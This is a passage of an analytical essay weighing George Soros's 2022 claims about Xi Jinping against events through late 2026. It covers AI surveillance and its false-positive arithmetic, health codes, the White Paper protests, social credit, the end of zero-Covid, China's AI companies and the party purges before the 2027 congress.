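*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", which would arise even if the data were good. A program that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the police act. If the threshold is low, the police will harass many innocent people, but if it is high, they will miss real opponents.

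Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate test can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that a million people include 100 opponents, and that a test gives the right answer 99% of the time for opponents and innocents alike. It will catch 99 opponents, but it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags will be real opponents.

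The police can then ignore the alerts, in which case they have wasted their money, or pursue them and make enemies of thousands of innocent people. A test that was right 99.99% of the time would wrongly flag only about 100 people, so half of those flagged would be real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they write that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic". But they give good reasons to doubt that any test can become that accurate. People switch to coded words or leave their phones at home to avoid detection, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors.

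Even the 99% test would be somewhat useful to a state like China's. It would narrow a million people to about 10,000 suspects, or 1%, and Pei estimates that the authorities already watch slightly less than 1% of the population. With millions of unpaid informants, the government can check many false leads.

False alarms don't always hurt the ruler much, either. The Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that Chinese officials will tolerate many of them to avoid missing a real threat. Xinjiang, where the state has detained Uyghurs on a vast scale, is the extreme case. Early versions of the police software there wrongly rated some people as high-risk, and according to Ryan and colleagues, police had orders to follow it without question. The people it misjudged had almost no way to hold the state accountable. The dilemma is therefore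 most serious for a ruler when the errors affect people who can push back.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at finding a person whom the police already suspect. For example, a leak in 2026 exposed a police platform that had recorded one foreign journalist at the same intersection 78 times, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026) by Human Rights in China (HRIC). The report also mentions documents about Geedge Networks, a Chinese company developing tools to estimate a person's "political risk" before they take any public action. The calibration dilemma applies to this kind of prediction, and there is no public evidence yet on how well the tools work.

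### Health codes and the White Paper protests

China's pandemic controls provide two tests of these arguments. A red health code could confine a person to home, and some people received one with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan could not withdraw their savings after a corruption scandal. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

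This episode is a poor example of a failure of control by threshold, though it has been presented as one. If the reports are right, the officials knew exactly whom they wanted to stop and deliberately changed those people's health codes. That requires a database and the ability to change a person's code, but no prediction. The episode shows how convenient this ability is for local officials. It also shows a drawback of using it, because anyone with a phone could now suspect that a red code had nothing to do with the virus. Depositors still protested that July, and the protest ended in violence.

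The larger test began on November 24, when a fire in a high-rise in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese blamed the lockdown for the deaths, and thousands protested in several cities. Weber describes the protests as probably the largest anti-government demonstrations since 1989. Many protesters held up sheets of blank white paper, which gave the protests their name and left censors no forbidden words to search for.

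Surveillance did not prevent the White Paper protests. Pei attributes this to the system's design, which monitors known threats and cannot predict unknown ones. He also told Cheung that the protests caught many officials off duty on a Saturday, and that officials in Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions from Beijing. That delay fits Soros's picture of a system in which waiting for orders is safer. Pan's simpler explanation is that the lockdowns had made daily life worse for too many people.

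Afterwards, police used the same surveillance to trace even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, then visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Pei's remark about masks therefore understates what police can do when they combine cameras with phone tracking and other records.

The protests disprove the idea of total control, but they are consistent with the finding by Beraja and colleagues that AI weakens one trigger of unrest. No one can count the people who have avoided protesting since 2022 because they expect the police to find them. Health codes further complicate Soros's argument. Without them, the government would have struggled to enforce zero-Covid for so long. Digital control probably helped Xi persist with the policy, and so helped create the anger that the police then had to contain.

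### Social credit

Soros was mostly wrong to picture social credit as one central database that judges everyone's loyalty. China has no single national score for each citizen. Government agencies and courts keep their records separately, and much of the system deals with companies. The best-known penalty is a ban on buying plane or high-speed rail tickets, which can apply to people who defy a court order to pay a debt. Some cities have given residents points for good conduct, with modest rewards. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often confused with the state's system, is a commercial score from Ant Group.

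Soros was closer to the truth about the popularity of social credit. When the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users in 2018, roughly 80% approved of it. The true figure could be lower, because people in China may hesitate to criticise a government programme in a survey. Kostka, Xu Xu and Xun Cao later ran an experiment on Chinese students and found that support dropped when they told students that the state could use the system for repression. Some of the approval therefore depends on people not knowing about that use, which is hard to reconcile with Soros's view that citizens knowingly accept a bargain.

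Research on other forms of surveillance suggests the same. The political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex that many Chinese people support facial recognition because of crime. Pan expects little opposition as long as most people see less street crime and never encounter the system's political side.

Xi had still not perfected social credit by 2025. In March that year, the party and government leadership issued 23 measures to standardise the records and tie the penalties to law. Pei thinks a simpler scheme, grid management, is more promising. It divides neighbourhoods into units of about 1,000 people and assigns each an attendant who patrols it and reports problems through a phone app.

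## Whether Xi's mistakes would cost him power

Matt Pottinger challenged Soros in the panel discussion after the Hoover speech, where Soros first made his case in full. Pottinger said that autocracies like Xi's have usually been short-lived, but that Xi would do everything he could to stay in power for life. He did not believe a popular revolt would remove Xi, and thought a conflict inside the party, started by disaffected elites, was more likely to.

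Pottinger may have been answering a claim that Soros did not write. According to the Hoover Institution, Soros argued that mishandling Covid could spur a popular revolt and end Xi's leadership, but the published text contains no such forecast. Soros did say that people's complaints about quarantine "can't be silenced" and that falling house prices would turn savers against Xi. But when he explained why Xi might never rise to the level of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, he pointed to "strong opposition" within the party. The Taipei Times (2022), which quoted the prepared remarks, also reported enemies within the party. Soros may have predicted a revolt when he spoke, but in the written version he and Pottinger agreed that the danger to Xi lay within the party.

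Oriana Skylar Mastro rejected more of the argument, saying that Americans tend to overestimate how vulnerable dictators are. She thought Xi's concentration of power had made him especially effective at rooting out corruption in the army and building a loyal, professional officer corps.

Pottinger said that Beijing had dismantled Hong Kong's liberal system even though the city brought the party enormous economic benefits, which raises another difficulty for Soros. If Xi knowingly accepts such losses, some of what Soros called mistakes are deliberate trade-offs, and better information would not change Xi's mind.

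### The forecasts and their outcomes

Soros made several forecasts in the two speeches that events have since tested.

| Forecast | Speech | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xi might not get a third term | Hoover and Davos | He got it in October 2022 |
| The Politburo might not give Xi a free hand in choosing its next members | Davos | He filled the top posts with allies |
| Xi would never reverse zero-Covid | Davos | He abandoned it in December 2022 |
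| The second quarter of 2022 would show whether Xi had restored confidence in property | Hoover | He had not |
| The property slump would deepen | Hoover | Prices were still falling in late 2025 |
| The lockdowns could help turn global inflation into a depression | Davos | The world economy grew by about 3% in 2022 |

Soros said only that the first two "may" happen, so the congress could not strictly prove him wrong, but its outcome was about as bad for his argument as it could have been. Xi and six allies took all seven seats on the Politburo Standing Committee. Premier Li Keqiang, who was not in Xi's circle, left the committee. Three months later, after the protests and the end of zero-Covid, ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023) still credited Xi with a strong political base "despite policy errors and economic headwinds".

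Soros was more accurate about the economy. In the second quarter of 2022, China's output was officially only 0.4% higher than a year earlier. Home sales fell by nearly a third in the first half of the year, and that summer buyers in many cities stopped paying mortgages on unfinished apartments. The Shanghai lockdown caused part of this, so the quarter's results can't all be attributed to Xi's handling of property. But the slump continued for years after the lockdowns ended. The Egmont Institute's *The (In)Auspicious Number Four* lists falling property prices and low consumer confidence among China's problems in October 2025.

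Soros's predictions were therefore good on China's economy and BlackRock's clients but poor on Xi's career, which he had expected the economy to decide.

Soros was also wrong to say at Hoover that Evergrande was "in receivership". The developer had defaulted the month before, and officials from Guangdong province were helping to manage its debts, but no court had removed the company from its owners' control. A lender had just appointed receivers over one plot of Evergrande's land in Hong Kong, which may explain the mistake. A Hong Kong court did not order the company's liquidation until January 2024.

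At Davos, Soros said that China's vaccine offered "very little protection against new variants". That was roughly true of infection, which hardly any vaccine prevented for long once Omicron arrived, but wrong about severe illness. Researchers in Hong Kong found that during the city's Omicron wave in early 2022, two doses of the Sinovac vaccine cut the risk of severe illness or death among people over 60 by about 70%, and two doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine cut it by almost 90%. After three doses, the two vaccines protected people about equally well. Xi's more serious problem was that many of the oldest people in mainland China had not had three doses.

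### The end of zero-Covid

On 7 December 2022, less than seven months after Soros said "never", Beijing announced its broadest easing of controls since the pandemic began. Soros had reasoned that Xi could not change course because he could not admit a mistake, but Xi changed course without admitting one. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how state messages moved from a "people's war" to reassurance and self-care, while senior officials told the public that the virus had "weakened". The authorities also suppressed discussion of the protests. Soros overlooked that a ruler who can censor public debate to this extent can drop a failed policy with less political damage than an elected leader.

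Soros's account of the "guilty secret" implied a better forecast, which he did not state. If waiting for a third term kept Xi silent about the vaccines, he would have more freedom to change course after the party congress. Xi dropped the zero-Covid policy within seven weeks of the congress ending.

Soros later attributed the timing of the announcement to popular pressure, and the White Paper protests did come less than two weeks before it. But the government had already begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, when it shortened quarantine and told local officials to stop excessive testing. The protests cannot explain that earlier step, though they may well explain why the second one was rushed.

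The spread of Omicron explains more of Xi's decision to abandon zero-COVID. By late November, China was reporting a record of about 40,000 new infections a day, and testing whole cities and isolating every contact could no longer contain the virus, so Xi was partly giving up a policy that had already stopped working.

The third explanation is cost. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention "mounting economic and administrative strain", and local governments were paying for repeated tests just as their income from land sales collapsed. The three explanations overlap. Omicron was probably the main cause, because a faster-spreading virus meant more lockdowns, which cost more and made people angrier.

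It is harder to say whether bad news reached Xi late. He kept to zero-Covid for most of 2022 although Omicron had put the policy in doubt by January, and that delay fits Soros's view that he was badly informed. But on 25 May, the day after Soros's Davos speech, Li Keqiang told about 100,000 officials by video link that the economy was in some respects worse off than in 2020. Xi can hardly have missed a warning that so many people heard. The delay would also make sense if he knew the damage the policy was doing but did not want to change course before the party congress.

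The disorderly exit from zero-Covid is better evidence for Soros. The government lifted the controls at the start of winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster, and the wave that followed overwhelmed hospitals and morgues. An orderly exit would have needed months of vaccination and stockpiling, but officials had good reason not to be seen preparing for the end of a policy that Xi was still defending in public. If that is why they were unprepared, fear of Xi caused harm even if he was fully informed about the epidemic. There is no public record that shows whether this was the reason.

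### The revision at Munich

In Munich in February 2023, Soros called zero-Covid Xi's "biggest blunder" and said the chaotic exit from the policy had shaken people's trust in the party. He thought China might already be undergoing a revolution and that its situation met "all the preconditions for regime change or revolution". These remarks come much closer than anything in the Hoover text to the popular revolt that Pottinger had disputed.

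Yet Soros did not expect Xi, who controlled the instruments of repression, to fall soon. He expected change to come through an "opaque process" over a longer period. In 2022 he had tied his forecasts to a congress and a particular quarter. His new forecast, that Xi would not stay in office for life, had no date and would be proved wrong only if Xi died in office.

Nearly four years have passed without a revolution. Soros named popular anger and distrust of the party as preconditions for one, but he did not say who would organise the public, whereas Pottinger had at least named a group with the means to act.

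### Party control and China's AI companies

AI is a demanding test of Soros's claim that party control makes private companies less dynamic, because the party supervises the industry closely. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that since March 2022, large platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator and update the filings when the systems change. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the first to file. Later rules for generative AI added identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions.

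Chinese companies still innovated under these rules. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that anyone could download and run and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. Alibaba, whose humbling Soros had described in 2021, now makes Qwen, one of the most widely used families of open models. The Asia Society's *China 5* (2026) credits China with global leadership in several subfields of AI, as well as in electric vehicles, batteries and robotics. This record agrees with the finding by Beraja and colleagues that police contracts were associated with more new software, and is hard to reconcile with a general loss of dynamism.

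The test has weaknesses. The government badly wants the AI industry to succeed, so it may tolerate more from AI companies than it did from tutoring firms and property developers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and attracted little official attention until it was successful. Nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built with less supervision, and because America limits chip exports, the party alone cannot be blamed for how far they trail the leading American laboratories.

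Soros's mechanism may apply more to officials than to engineers. In *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026), Shengyu Wang of the Asia Society says that innovation needs a tolerance for failure, while political discipline makes any misstep "personally ruinous" for local officials. These officials have to approve and fund many of the experiments that Beijing wants. The Asia Society assessment that praises China's technology also describes slower growth, fragile confidence and strained public finances. Soros predicted China's weak economy but not its strong technology companies. Brookings noted after the party meeting of October 2025 that the party seems to feel it has made significant technological progress since the zero-Covid years, so the leadership may see little reason to loosen its hold.

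### Xi before the congress of 2027

Xi has led the party for 14 years and is removing senior officials faster than before. The party's disciplinary commission punished 105 officials of ministerial rank or above between January and September 2026, up from 41 in the same months of 2025, according to *Xi verrouille le Parti avant de briguer un quatrième mandat* (Saillofest, 2026). Builders are enlarging Qincheng, the prison that holds the most sensitive political prisoners, from about 600 cells to at least 900.

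The effect was visible when the Central Committee, the party's wider leadership body, met in October. Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members named in 2022 attended, according to NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026), and many of those absent are believed to be under investigation. The committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including Zhang Youxia, formerly the country's most senior general.

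On 24 November Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, became the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to fall. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, said he had "no idea what got him in trouble". Soros had thought Xi might not be free to choose this Politburo. Xi did choose it, and he has since turned on a sixth of its 24 members. Either he misjudged them or they changed, but so far he has remained in power.

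Later events have weakened Mastro's example of the army. Of the seven members of the military commission in 2022, only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remain. Xi's control has allowed him to dismiss almost the entire high command without visible resistance, which supports her general view of dictators. But it has not produced the loyal and clean officer corps she described, at least in Xi's view.

Analysts disagree about whether purges on this scale show that Xi is strong. After an earlier round in October 2025, Chatham House's *China's leaders' meeting confirms Xi's authority* (2025) took the scale of the reshuffle as a sign of unchallenged authority, while the Egmont Institute described continuing rivalry between party factions. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of Brookings think the purges hurt Xi even without a rival. They write that he "can replace the men, but not the trust", as quoted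 in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), and warn that he may become more isolated.

The best evidence yet for the fragility claim also dates from this autumn. Government advisers and former officials told the Wall Street Journal that the purges had made key parts of the government reluctant to act. According to the article, excerpted in Political Wire's *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern* (2026), officials are in some cases withholding bad news from Xi, and in others "making up good news to please him". Soros said almost exactly this in 2022 but offered little evidence. The Journal's sources are anonymous and some no longer work in government, but Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo about a similar pattern. Officials face punishment both for mistakes and for doing nothing, so they document everything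 and report "the numbers the superiors want".

Xi knows at least part of this. In a speech published in October, he complained that officials carry out some instructions wrongly or not at all, and that some proclaim loyalty while doing as they please. His remedy is more discipline, which Mittelstaedt expects to produce more of the same behaviour. Xi can therefore know that his officials deceive him without knowing which of today's figures are false.

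None of this has produced a visible challenger. Wu (2025), in *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress*, found no serious challenge to Xi's leadership and thought it unrealistic to expect him not to seek a fourth term. Wu wrote before the latest purges, but most analysts still expect Xi to get a fourth term at the congress in the second half of 2027. Outsiders would probably not see a plot of the kind Pottinger had in mind until it succeeded or failed, so the lack of a visible challenger is only modest evidence that Xi is safe. The purges also give more of the elite a grievance while removing the people best placed to act on one.

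In *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term*, Czin (2025) expected the main question in 2027 to be whether Xi names an heir. Few observers now think he will. An heir would gain power that Xi could not fully control, but without one the party has no agreed way to replace him if he falls ill. Xi will be 74 at the 2027 party congress and 79 by the end of a fourth term.
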